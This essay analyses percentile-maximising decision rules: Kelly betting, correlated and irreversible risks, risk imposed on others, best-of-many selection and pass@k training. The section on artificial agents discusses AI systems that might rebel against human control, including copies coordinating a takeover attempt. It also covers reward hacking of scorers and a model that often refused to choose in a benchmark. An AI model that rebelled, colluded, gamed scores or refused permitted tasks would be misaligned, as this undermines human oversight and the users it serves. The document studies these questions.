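She has no such excuse when the odds are against her. Suppose she bets on red at a roulette wheel with a single zero, where red wins 18 times in 37. A Kelly bettor would stake nothing. Over 100 spins, the 99th-percentile number of wins is 60, so the 99th-percentile maximiser has a shadow probability of 60% and stakes a fifth of her wealth on every spin, as a Kelly bettor would on the 60% coin. Her median result is a loss of about 91% of her money. Under her rule, she would decline to bet only if she faced roughly 7,400 spins or more.

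Requiring the same stake each time restrains her. If she can vary her stakes over ten flips of the 60% coin, she maximizes her 99th-percentile wealth by betting everything on heads nine times and skipping the tenth flip. She has a 1.008% chance of winning all nine bets, so her 99th-percentile wealth is 512 instead of 39.7, but she loses everything in the other 99% of cases.

The committed investor in the model of He and colleagues gets a higher median than the Kelly investor in the same way, by accepting worse results in half of all cases. This also holds over a longer series of bets, because a bettor who can vary her stakes always has a use for money that she would otherwise keep in the cases her criterion ignores. Percentile rules therefore agree with Kelly only if the bettor is prevented from varying her stakes as her rule would recommend.

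### Why every percentile leads to Kelly

The law of large numbers explains the agreement when the stake is constant. Over many independent flips, the proportion of heads is almost certainly close to 60%, even in the luckiest or unluckiest 1% of cases. The shadow probability for any fixed percentile therefore approaches the true probability, and the stake approaches 20%. Long proves the general result for every level strictly between 0 and 1 and for bets with any finite number of outcomes.

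The stake that maximises a low percentile rises towards the Kelly stake as the series gets longer. A 1st-percentile maximiser assumes bad luck and doesn't bet on the coin at all unless the series has more than about 130 flips. A 99th-percentile maximiser stakes more than the Kelly amount, and her stake comes within one percentage point of it only when the series has at least about 52,000 flips, which would take more than 140 years at one bet a day.

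Even then, the two bettors end up with very different amounts of money. Her stake exceeds Kelly's by about 2.28/√n, and a small excess lowers her typical growth per bet in proportion to its square, so to 1/n. Over n bets, these reductions add up to the same total however long the series is. In the limit, her median wealth is about one fifteenth of the Kelly bettor's, while her 99th-percentile wealth is about fifteen times as high.

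The gap is already close to this after 300 flips from a start of $25. She stakes about a third of her wealth on each flip. Her median is about $570, compared with the Kelly bettor's $10,504, and her 99th percentile is about $600 million, compared with $35 million. Long's result concerns growth per bet, which a factor of fifteen spread over a very large number of bets barely changes. Long calls the result first-order and leaves finer comparisons open.

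The convergence also requires conditions that many real choices don't meet:

- The bets must be independent. If one flip settles all 10,000 bets, the bettor in effect faces a single bet, and the 99th-percentile maximiser stakes everything.
- Stakes must be divisible. Haghani and Dewey's players couldn't bet less than a cent, so anyone down to her last four cents could no longer stake 20%. A person who must stake everything or nothing never gets to choose the Kelly stake, however long the series.
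- Gains must multiply. In the discussion of *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, a post on LessWrong by SimonM, John Wentworth gave the example of high-frequency traders, who often couldn't use twice as much money if they had it because their opportunities are limited in size.

### Is the agreement a reason to follow Kelly?

SimonM started a dispute about what justifies the Kelly rule by arguing in a post that people focus too much on logarithmic utility and too little on repetition. Someone who doesn't know her utility function still wants a way to bet repeatedly without risking ruin, and the Kelly rule is one.

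Wentworth gave a more precise argument. When returns multiply and bets are independent, the logarithm of final wealth is a sum of independent terms. Over a long series of bets, this sum is almost certain to be close, in proportion, to the number of bets times the average logarithmic return. Someone who maximises the mode (the most likely value), the median or any other fixed quantile will therefore end up using the Kelly rule.

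Demski replied that this was a severely non-Bayesian step, because it leaves out the rare cases in which a bettor keeps winning, and those cases account for most of the average. Betting everything on each of 300 flips would turn $25 into about $14 trillion trillion on average, although the chance of winning all 300 is practically zero. An agent who valued every dollar equally would accept those odds, and she would have no reason to choose differently because the bet is repeated. Wentworth agreed that anyone using the argument should make the step explicit.

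Demski went further in "Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility". Demski had already argued that maximising a fixed quantile is a bad principle in general because of the disasters it ignores. If that's right, it's hard to see why the principle should be trusted to justify Kelly. In a long series of bets, the stake hardly depends on τ, which answers the complaint that the choice of τ is arbitrary. But this agreement among percentiles doesn't show that any of them was a good thing to maximise.

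Demski also doubted that the agreement was as close as it sounded, because one more win or loss changes a bettor's wealth by a substantial fraction, however many bets she has made. Wentworth answered that the errors become small on a logarithmic scale. Demski replied that this would not much reassure someone with logarithmic utility, who cares about the ratio between two amounts of money. The factor of fifteen supports Demski, since a person with logarithmic utility would consider it a large loss.

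A commenter on *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility* made the best case for the other side, which is that Kelly eventually beats any given rival strategy at every quantile, though no single number of bets is enough for all quantiles at once. This comes close to stochastic dominance. Against a rival who always stakes 25% on the 60% coin, for example, Kelly pulls ahead at the 99th percentile after roughly 8,000 flips, and at the 99.9th after roughly 15,000. However, the argument requires the rival's stake to stay fixed as the series gets longer. Someone maximising the 99th percentile adjusts their stake to the length of the series, so Kelly never overtakes them at that percentile.

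Demski did accept one argument for Kelly that seemed not to depend on logarithmic utility. SimonM had cited a result that any other strategy beats Kelly at most half the time, which would matter to people who want to be richer than their neighbours. As stated, the claim is false for a single flip, because someone who stakes 21% finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor whenever the coin lands heads, which happens 60% of the time. In the long run, however, a bettor who always stakes some other fixed fraction is almost certain to fall behind the Kelly bettor. Wentworth considered this the property that makes Kelly interesting, because it suggests that Kelly bettors should do well under natural selection.

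A different defence tries to derive Kelly from expected utility, by arguing that a long series of future bets might make almost anyone value money now as if her utility were logarithmic. Demski had hoped to show this but found a counterexample in work by the economist Jan Mossin. For some utility functions, the best fraction of wealth to stake is the same however many bets remain. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of her wealth stakes 38% of it on the 60% coin whether she faces one flip or a thousand.

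*Why Bet Kelly?* finds more support for Kelly betting in other utility functions. It considers a donor for whom the number of lives saved rises in proportion to her money up to a limit and then stops rising. When she works backwards through a series of favourable bets, the value of her money before the series looks much more like a logarithm, though it remains bounded. She may therefore have a good reason to bet roughly as Kelly recommends, but that reason comes from how she values her final results, not from percentiles.

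Demski still thinks Kelly is a decent rule of thumb, because people's utility seems to be roughly logarithmic in money. That reason applies to short series of bets as well as long ones. A person with logarithmic utility stakes 20% on the coin even if she will flip it only once. For the same single flip, a 99th-percentile maximiser stakes everything and is indifferent between heads and tails.

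## Acting at scale: shared errors, ruin and other people's losses

A decision can have large-scale effects because an agent repeats the same act many times, because one act affects many people, or because many copies of one decision-maker make the same choice. The harm a percentile rule does at that scale depends mostly on whether the outcomes are correlated.

Take an act with a normally distributed result, a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Its 99th-percentile value is −1 + 2.33 = 1.33, so a 99th-percentile maximiser accepts it, although it has an 84% chance of leaving her worse off. If she has to perform n such acts or none, and the results are independent, the 99th percentile of her total is

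−n + 2.33√n.

This is 0.2 for five acts and −0.3 for six, so she refuses any package of six or more. Independence gives her the same protection here as in the series of 1,000 gambles, provided she applies her rule to the whole plan.

Now suppose that one cause determines all the results, so that every act turns out like the first. The total is n times the result of a single act, and its 99th percentile is 1.33n. She values 1,000 acts at about 1,330, although the average total is −1,000 and the chance of a loss is still 84%. Applying the rule to the whole plan never gives her a reason to stop, because each further act raises the 99th percentile even as it lowers the average total.

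### Partly correlated acts

Most real cases are somewhere between these two. Suppose any two of the acts have correlation ρ, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always turn out alike.

1. The variance of the total is n + n(n − 1)ρ. Each act adds 1, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of acts adds ρ.
2. The 99th percentile of the total is therefore −n + 2.33√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).
3. Dividing by n gives the value per act, −1 + 2.33√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).
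4. As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks to nothing, and the value per act approaches −1 + 2.33√ρ.

This limit is positive when ρ is greater than 1/2.33², or about 0.18. Above that level, she does not object, however many acts there are.

| Correlation | 1 act | 10 acts | 100 acts | 1,000 acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −77 | −926 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −23 | −261 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 18 | 165 |
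| 1 | 1.3 | 13 | 133 | 1,326 |

Whatever the correlation, 1,000 acts lose 1,000 on average. At a correlation of 0.25, they have a 98% chance of ending in a loss, but she still values them at 165.

Another way to explain 0.18 is that the average of many acts with correlation ρ never becomes steadier than the average of 1/ρ independent acts. At 0.18, 1/ρ is between five and six, which is also where she began to refuse packages of independent acts. With a higher correlation, even a million acts protect her less than six independent ones.

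The threshold is much lower when the acts are only slightly bad. For acts that each have a mean of −m and a standard deviation of σ, the threshold is (m/(2.33σ))². With a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.002 is enough. Few large sets of similar decisions are likely to have a lower correlation.

Software is an obvious source of correlated errors, because a million copies of one program can all misjudge a risk in the same direction. When a million people each misjudge it in their own way, many of the mistakes cancel out. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) expect a few companies and models to dominate at first among AI agents, systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision. A handful of systems may then in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. They cite flash crashes,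 sudden collapses in markets dominated by high-frequency traders, as an example of what fast, numerous and often correlated systems can do.

### Irreversible losses

Some losses end the series of acts, whereas the totals above assume that a later gain can offset any loss. Suppose each act yields 1 but carries an independent 5% chance of ruin, which wipes out all earlier gains and prevents further acts. The chance of surviving n acts is 0.95ⁿ, which is 1.04% after 89 acts and 0.99% after 90.

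A 99th-percentile maximiser planning the whole series therefore ignores the risk of ruin in any plan of fewer than 90 acts. Her chance of surviving such a plan is above 1%, so she values n acts at n. Her best plan is to perform 89, which she values at 89 although it has a 99% chance of ruining her. A median maximiser would stop after 13, when her chance of survival is still just above one half. Someone who maximises her average result wouldn't perform even one if ruin were more than 19 times as bad as the payment is good. The 99th-percentile maximiser would perform 89 whether ruin meant losing a year's income or her life.

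Making each act safer doesn't help much, because she then performs more of them. If each act carries a risk r, she stops after roughly 4.6/r acts, so she could leave about 46,000 of Armstrong's 1 in 10,000 risks unguarded.

As with the 1,000 gambles, an agent who applies the rule to each act separately never stops. An agent who keeps replanning never stops either, because after she survives 50 acts, her best plan is to perform another 89.

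Correlation has a different effect when a single failure would ruin everybody. If 1,000 copies of an agent each perform one such act, with a 5% chance of failure, and the failures are independent, ruin is practically certain. If the failures all have the same cause, the probability of ruin is 5%. The group is then much safer, and the rule accepts any number of acts because it ignores that 5%. But if each failure ruins only the copy that caused it, independent failures destroy about 50 of the 1,000 copies, and the rest may be able to make good the loss. A common cause usually destroys no copies, but has a 5% chance of destroying all 1,000 and leaving none to repair the damage.

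### Errors in estimating a high percentile

So far the agent has known the probabilities. In practice she has to estimate them, and high percentiles are hard to estimate because few observations fall in that part of the distribution. With 100 independent observations, there is a 37% chance that none lies above the true 99th percentile.

For a large sample of n observations, the standard error of an estimated τ-quantile is approximately

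√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q),

where q is the true quantile and f(q) is the density there, meaning how thickly outcomes are packed around that point. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the density at the 99th percentile is 0.0267/σ. The formula then gives about 3.7σ/√n. The standard error of the mean is σ/√n, so the 99th percentile has 3.7 times the error, and she would need about 14 times as much data to estimate it equally well.

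She can roughly halve the error, to 1.9σ/√n, by assuming that the distribution is normal, estimating its mean and standard deviation, and calculating the 99th percentile from those. But this relies on the normal distribution being accurate far out in the tail, where she has the least data to check it.

Choosing between many options makes the problem worse. Someone who estimates the value of each option and picks the highest tends to pick one she has overestimated, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Suppose k options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard error s. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.5s when k is 10 and by 2.5s when k is 100. With 100 options, 1,000 observations on each and a standard deviation of 1, someone choosing by the mean overestimates her choice by 0.08 on average, compared with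 0.30 for someone choosing by the 99th percentile. If some options have less data than others, the highest estimate is also more likely to belong to a poorly measured one.

The curse also affects rules that don't use percentiles. A standard correction is to pull each estimate towards the group's average in proportion to the estimate's likely error. A percentile maximiser needs a larger correction and has less data to base it on.

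An error of this kind matters more on a large scale because it affects every act that follows from the same choice. In the earlier example of an act with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, suppose that part of the spread is the agent's own uncertainty about the mean, so that the policy of performing such acts may be better or worse than she thinks. If this uncertainty has a standard deviation of s, the acts have a correlation of s². Over a long series, ordinary luck averages out and the result depends on whether the policy was a good one. A correlation above the threshold of 0.18 then means that she sees more than a 1% chance that the policy is favourable on average. If she must adopt the policy for good or not at all, that chance is enough for her to adopt it, even if she is 98% sure that it is harmful.

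If she acted repeatedly, she could watch the early results and stop if they were bad. An agent who goes by averages might also try an unpromising policy a few times to see whether it works. But thousands of copies acting at the same moment have no early results to learn from.

### Imposing risks on other people

Someone who ruins only herself can say that it was her own money or her own life, but she can't say this when she chooses for a thousand other people. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2022) asks whose attitude to risk should govern such a choice. The decision-maker might be free to use any rational attitude, including her own, might have to use the one attitude required of everyone who chooses for others, or might have to defer to the people affected.

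In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed the Risk Principle for choosing on someone else's behalf. We should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Buchak's example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. He needs everyone's permission to drive them without belts, but he doesn't need permission to make them late by repairing the belts, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to take the risk.

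Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, defends the weaker principle that when serious harm is possible, the more risk-averse members of a group deserve extra weight. In the paper's example, eight hikers are roped together below the summit of a dangerous mountain, and if the leader falls on the next section, everyone falls with her. They all value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but five would take the risk and three would not. The leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

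Pettigrew does not treat this extra weight as a veto, however. He thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people consider them too dangerous. He also objects that Buchak's principle would forbid taking a risk for an acquaintance if there were a one-in-a-million chance that she would refuse it. And when nobody can come to harm, he sees nothing wrong with choosing the riskier option for a cautious companion, such as the riskier of two pleasant holiday destinations.

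Clatterbuck and colleagues question whether caution should be the default. A financial planner who is more cautious than his client protects her from losses but also deprives her of a chance at gains she would have liked, and she could reasonably complain about that too. Assuming that the losses matter more is already risk-averse. This is a fair objection to extreme caution, and it might justify a planner in buying more shares than a nervous client would. It doesn't support a planner who maximises the 99th percentile, because he would give up both her savings and her likely gains for a 1% chance of something larger.

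None of these principles would let the hikers' leader choose by the 99th percentile. Under that rule, she would continue whenever the group had at least a 1% chance of reaching the summit unhurt, even if all eight wanted to turn back. Deference would allow choosing this way only if the hikers shared her attitude, and estimates of people's own levels of τ are mostly around 0.4. Her best hope is the permissive view, which allows her to use any rational attitude, but she would still have to show that hers is rational.

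Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which Pettigrew uses, is the best-known theory that allows for different attitudes to risk, but it doesn't allow for hers. A function R transforms the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome, and a risk-seeking agent's R gives extra weight to the best outcomes. If R jumped from 0 to 1 at a probability of 1%, all the weight would fall on a single outcome and the formula would return the 99th-percentile value. But a percentile rule breaks Buchak's requirements that R be continuous, so that small changes in probability have small effects, and strictly increasing, so that every outcome counts for something.

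Risk aversion on behalf of others also raises difficulties when humanity's survival is at stake. Pettigrew imagines a donor choosing between a charity that reduces the risk of human extinction and one that works for a peaceful end to humanity. He assumes a 1% chance of extinction within a century, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a very long and happy future, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a very long and miserable one, with almost all the remaining probability on a future that is good but not wonderful. If the value of a future is its total happiness minus its total suffering, a donor who goes by averages supports the first charity, but a moderately risk-averse donor supports the second because she gives so much weight to the miserable future. Pettigrew doesn't say which assumption to give up, but he expects many readers to reject the assumption about value.

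A donor who chooses by the 99th percentile has no preference among the charities, because her 99th-percentile outcome is the moderately good future whichever one she supports. The happy future is far too unlikely to affect that outcome, which would stay the same even if the chance of extinction rose from 1% to 90%.

Others have criticised the larger theory that Buchak builds on the Risk Principle, which gives more weight to the interests of worse-off people when distributing benefits. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Buchak's method can recommend choices that every rational individual affected would reject. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects the assumption that parties to a social contract should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Both objections concern how to combine many people's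 interests, and neither helps a defender of the 99th percentile. The 99th-percentile rule already overrides unanimous preferences, for example when following it means giving up the certain rescue of 999 people for a 1% chance of rescuing 1,000.

### Attitudes to risk in artificial agents

Clatterbuck and colleagues apply these questions to the companies that develop AI agents. A developer owes its users a duty of care, which it can breach recklessly, by ignoring a risk it knows about, or negligently, by never checking for risks. They imagine a developer that offers financial assistants with different attitudes to risk. The most risk-seeking one puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies, and will very probably lose everything. They ask whether it would be responsible to offer such an assistant even to a client who wants one, and suggest that developers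 may have to set limits. A client who chooses a risky assistant for her own savings takes on some of the responsibility. But when a self-driving car speeds to get its passenger to work on time, it also endangers other drivers, who haven't agreed to the risk.

They also expect harm to people who never use the agents. If many risk-seeking agents enter a market, they may drive up prices and force everyone else to accept unwanted risks, much as cautious drivers have to speed up when the traffic around them is well over the limit.

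Their argument is about risk-seeking in general, and a percentile maximiser is an odd case because it may reject a long shot at a small scale but take it at a larger one. Suppose a $2 lottery ticket has a 1 in 300 million chance of a $20 million jackpot. An assistant that maximises the 99th percentile of one client's wealth won't buy it, because the chance is too small to affect that percentile. But a fund with $6 million can buy three million different tickets, which gives it a 1% chance of the jackpot. Ignoring smaller prizes, the same rule values this purchase at a gain of $14 million, although the tickets return only $200,000 on average.

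Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, make a different case for caution. They worry about an AI system that turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend and considers rebelling against human control. Their proposal is to pay such systems to cooperate, and to train them beforehand to be risk-averse about resources, so that a modest but likely payment is worth more to them than a gamble on taking over. If a system thinks that it has a 50% chance of success and cares about resources in simple proportion to their amount, it will settle for nothing less than half of everything. Thornley and MacAskill recommend aiming for a utility function of the form

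u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. This function levels off, so even the whole universe is worth no more than 1. With α at 0.01, a promise of $394 is enough, even if the system sees only a 51% chance that people will keep it.

The same calculation gives a much worse result for a 99th-percentile maximiser. If it thinks rebellion has at least a 1% chance of success, it values rebellion as highly as certain victory and will reject any payment smaller than what victory would bring. With a 1% chance, a system that maximised average resources would accept a guaranteed payment of little more than a hundredth of the total. Below 1%, the percentile maximiser ignores the possibility of success and will cooperate for almost anything. But that safety disappears if there are several copies. Thornley and MacAskill point out that copies might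 care as much about resources going to each other as about their own. Two such copies, each with an independent 0.9% chance of success, have a 1.8% chance between them, so they would rebel if they planned together.

Choosing by a low percentile instead can also lead to bad behaviour. Thornley and MacAskill warn that a system made too risk-averse may prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving $394 for its cooperation. An agent that maximises the 10th percentile would steal the $10, because its 10th-percentile outcome from cooperating is zero.

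*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about current language models' attitudes to risk. Each model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a certain amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The paper estimated the certain amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. Among OpenAI's full-size models, this rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the paper counts as risk-neutral. Newer models in general came closer to maximising the average. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

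A percentile maximiser would value this gamble at either 20 tokens or nothing. The newer models therefore do not maximise a percentile of their tokens, at least in these choices. But Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, and they say that small chances of extreme results may matter more for safety. They also caution that answers about lotteries might not predict how a model acts on its own.

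### When a large actor can pool risks

A defender can reply that large actors have less to fear from risk than individuals do. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse to play once but gladly play 100 times. Each toss gains $125 on average, and the chance of being behind after 100 tosses is only about 7%.

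Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* develops this into an argument about design. An automated rescue centre has to send its team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A human coordinator who faces this choice once could reasonably prefer the certain rescue. But the system's designer settles many such choices together. Over 100 independent cases, the certain option saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that a system acting on behalf of its designers or regulators should choose the option with the best average outcome in each case, while one acting for an individual user may have to match the user's caution.

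Thoma argues against risk aversion, but the same calculation counts equally against risk seeking. If the team at the second accident instead has a 2% chance of saving two people, choosing between that and the certain rescue is the earlier 2% gamble with lives as the stakes. A 99th-percentile centre that takes each case separately always accepts the gamble, and over 100 cases it saves about four people instead of 100. A designer who applies the same rule to all 100 cases together, fixing in advance how many teams to send to the second kind of accident, sends only one. Pooling the cases this way limits the rule's average loss to about one life.

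It works because Thoma assumes the cases are independent. Suppose instead that every rescue at the second kind of accident depends on the same untested piece of equipment, which has a 2% chance of working. Sending all 100 teams there has a 2% chance of saving 200 people and a 98% chance of saving nobody. The 99th-percentile outcome is 200 people saved, compared with 100 for the certain rescues, so a designer who applies the rule to the whole plan sends every team to the second kind of accident.

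Correlation also limits how much an actor can reduce risk by pooling, even when each risk is worth taking. Suppose that each act gains 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If 10,000 acts are independent, the chance of an overall loss is negligible. If each pair of acts has a correlation of only 0.01, the chance is about 16%, and adding more acts hardly reduces it. An insurer can spread its policies over different regions, and a company that deploys AI systems can use several developed separately.

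A 99th-percentile maximiser would do the opposite and, where she could, make all her acts depend on one event. For 100 acts of this kind, the 99th percentile of the total is 33 if they are independent and 243 if they all depend on one event. The average total is 10 either way, but the chance of an overall loss rises from 16% to 46%.

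## When only the best of many attempts counts

In the cases so far, somebody has had to live with every result. But an inventor who tries a hundred cheap designs can sell the one that works and throw the rest away. In that position, a high percentile can be the right thing to maximise.

### The best of 69 draws

Suppose a chemist makes N batches of a material and keeps only the best. The batches vary in quality independently of each other, and F(x) is the probability that a single batch has quality x or less.

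1. The best batch has quality x or less only if all N batches do, which has probability F(x)^N.
2. The median quality of the best batch is therefore the x at which F(x)^N = 1/2.
3. Taking the Nth root of both sides gives F(x) = 2^(−1/N).

The median of the best of N independent draws is the 2^(−1/N)-quantile of a single draw. For N = 69, this is 0.990, the 99th percentile.

| Number of draws | Percentile of one draw that equals the median of the best |
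| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50th |
| 5 | 87.1th |
| 10 | 93.3th |
| 69 | 99.0th |
| 693 | 99.9th |

The derivation assumes a distribution without gaps, but the match is nearly as good when there are gaps. For example, a ticket with a 1% chance of winning has a 50.02% chance of winning at least once in 69 independent attempts.

Now let the chemist choose between a steady method and an erratic one, both with normally distributed quality.

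| | Steady method | Erratic method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average quality of one batch | 60 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 15 |
| Median of the best of 4 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Median of the best of 69 | 71.6 | 84.9 |

The erratic method is worse on average, but with 69 batches it gives a much better final product. With three batches or fewer she should use the steady method, with five or more the erratic one, and with four the choice hardly matters. The right percentile depends on how many attempts she has. Judging a single batch by its 99th percentile is also less reckless than it looks, because with 69 batches it amounts to judging the final product by its median.

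She gains nothing by dividing the 69 batches between the methods. A single batch from either method has too small a chance of reaching any given quality above 84.9, so no mixture gives the best batch an even chance of reaching it. She would have a reason to divide them only if batches made by the same method tended to share faults.

Additional attempts help less and less. With 690 batches, the median of the best erratic batch rises from 84.9 to 96.3, and with 6,900 it rises to 105.8, so each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln N) for the average value of the best of N normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This limit grows very slowly, so at some point the expected improvement no longer justifies running another batch.

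### What goes wrong when a condition fails

The chemist can use the 99th percentile because a failed batch does her little harm, her batches are independent, she can tell which one is best, and she can discard the rest. If any of these stops being true, she may do better with the steady method.

Suppose that any batch with a quality below 40 damages her equipment. About 17 of the 69 erratic batches do this, while the steady method almost never does. If each accident lowers the final quality by more than about 0.8 points, the steady method is better. If a single accident would end the project, her chance of completing all 69 erratic batches is about two in a billion.

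Correlation between batches can also remove the erratic method's advantage. If one impure ingredient determined the quality of every batch, the best of 69 would be no better than the first, with a median of 50 for the erratic method and 60 for the steady one. When any two batches from the same method have correlation ρ, the median of the best is roughly 50 + 35√(1 − ρ) for the erratic method and 60 + 12√(1 − ρ) for the steady one, so the steady method is better once ρ is above about 0.8. Unlike a planner who takes the 99th percentile of a total, the chemist wants her batches to be as independent as possible, because only independent batches give her 69 separate chances.

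Errors in measuring quality do less harm than one might expect, as long as they are random and of similar size for every batch. If the error has a standard deviation of 15, the batch she picks has an average true quality of about 75 with the erratic method and 64 with the steady one. The two averages become equal, at about 61, only when the error's standard deviation reaches about 45, three times the spread of the erratic batches.

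A checker that accepts some complete failures is more dangerous. Suppose a programmer generates many programs for a task and tests each one. The tests pass every correct program but also 2% of the incorrect ones. If 60% of the programs are correct, nearly 99% of those that pass are correct too. If only 1% are correct, about two thirds of those that pass are wrong, so the programmer needs more reliable tests when correct programs are rarer.

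Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *From Curiosity to Caution* deals with reward hacking in systems that generate many answers and return the highest-scoring one, and proposes a more pessimistic way to choose. The optimiser's curse applies here too, so generating more answers can make the problem worse.

Finally, she may have to keep every batch. Sixty-nine steady batches have a total quality of 4,140 on average, compared with 3,450 for the erratic ones. A surgeon choosing between two operations is in this position, because each patient has to live with their own result, even if another patient does extremely well.

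### Training on the top samples

Some reinforcement learning methods optimize directly for the best of many attempts. In this kind of machine learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a reward, and a training algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The standard objective is to maximize the average reward.

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, worked on a problem where the average is beside the point. They wanted to recover a formula, such as x³ + x² + x, from a set of data points. Their neural network wrote candidate formulas one symbol at a time, and each formula earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how well it fitted the data. Only the best formula mattered in the end, so they replaced the average reward with

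J(ε) = the average of R over outputs with R ≥ R_ε,

where R is the reward and R_ε is its (1 − ε)-quantile. With ε = 0.05, for example, J is the average reward of the top 5% of outputs. They called the resulting training method a risk-seeking policy gradient. It repeats four steps:

1. Generate a batch of formulas and calculate their rewards.
2. Find the (1 − ε)-quantile of the rewards and drop every formula below it.
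3. Make the remaining formulas more likely, in proportion to how far their rewards exceed the quantile.
4. Save the best formula found so far.

Petersen and colleagues tested this on twelve standard formulas, with two million evaluations per run and a hundred runs per formula. A run counted as a success only if the network found exactly the right formula. The risk-seeking version succeeded in 83.6% of runs, compared with 46.7% for an otherwise identical version trained on the average. On x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, the figures were 100% and 1%. A third version, which trained on a stored list of the best formulas so far, reached 75.2%, so most of the improvement seems to come from concentrating on good samples rather than from this particular objective.

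When the target was √x, the risk-seeking version produced formulas with a lower average reward than the network trained on the average. That didn't matter here, since the risk-seeking version found the right formula in 96% of runs, compared with only 5% for the other network.

### Pass@k and max@k

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied a similar idea to language models. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem k times and an automatic checker picks out any correct answer. If each attempt at problem x succeeds with probability p(x), the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k. Pass@k is the average of this chance over all problems:

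pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p(x))^k].

Pass@1 is the success rate of a single answer. When answers can earn partial credit, such as for the share of tests a program passes, the corresponding measure is max@k, the average of the highest reward among k attempts.

Both measures take the average of the best result, not a percentile of it, so an expected-utility maximiser who keeps only her best attempt could adopt them without giving up any of the axioms of expected utility. The difference matters when successes are very rare. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of earning a million and otherwise earns nothing, the best of 69 attempts earns about 67,000 on average, but its median is zero. A percentile would also be a poor training target for a single problem with right and wrong answers, because it is always either 0 or 1 and a small improvement hardly ever changes it.

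However, pass@k also gives little weight to likely failures, though to a lesser degree than the percentile rule. Raising a problem's success rate by a small amount raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 8, this factor is 5.6 when the success rate is 5%, but only 0.06 when it is 50%. *RSPO* (2025) points out that a model that is right half the time has a less than one in a thousand chance of failing all ten attempts, so making it more reliable on that problem is redundant for pass@10. The added reliability would still help a person who can ask only once.

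In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) developed a way to train for any k up to the number of answers the model samples for each problem. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on new problems.

| Model and task | Trained for | Single answers correct | At least one of 16 correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, mathematics | 1 attempt | 51.2% | 56.8% |
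| Llama, mathematics | 8 attempts | 48.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemma, coding | 1 attempt | 37.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemma, coding | 8 attempts | 35.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama, ARC puzzles | 1 attempt | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama, ARC puzzles | 8 attempts | 29.7% | 43.1% |

On mathematics and coding, training for eight attempts improved the best of 16 attempts by 5 to 11 percentage points and made single answers about 2 points worse. On the ARC puzzles, where the solver must work out a visual rule from examples, it also made single answers much better. These puzzles were very hard for the models, and ordinary training stalled. During training, the Llama model found a correct answer at least once for 22% of the puzzles when trained for single attempts and for 89% when trained for eight. A training algorithm can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never produces, so the target that encouraged more exploration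 improved both measures here.

### What happens to the single answer

Training for pass@8 can lower average pass@1, even though any single problem's pass@8 rises only if its pass@1 does. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute this to averaging over problems. A model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a change that helps with one problem can hurt with another. Suppose a change to the parameters has the following effect on two problems.

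| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate, easy problem | 90% | 80% |
| Success rate, hard problem | 5% | 10% |
| Pass@1, average of both | 47.5% | 45.0% |
| Pass@8, average of both | 67% | 78% |

At least one of eight attempts at the easy problem is almost certain to succeed either way, so the damage barely affects pass@8. This happens only if the hard problems conflict with the rest. Barakat and colleagues prove that, without such a conflict, optimizing for pass@k does not work against optimizing for pass@1.

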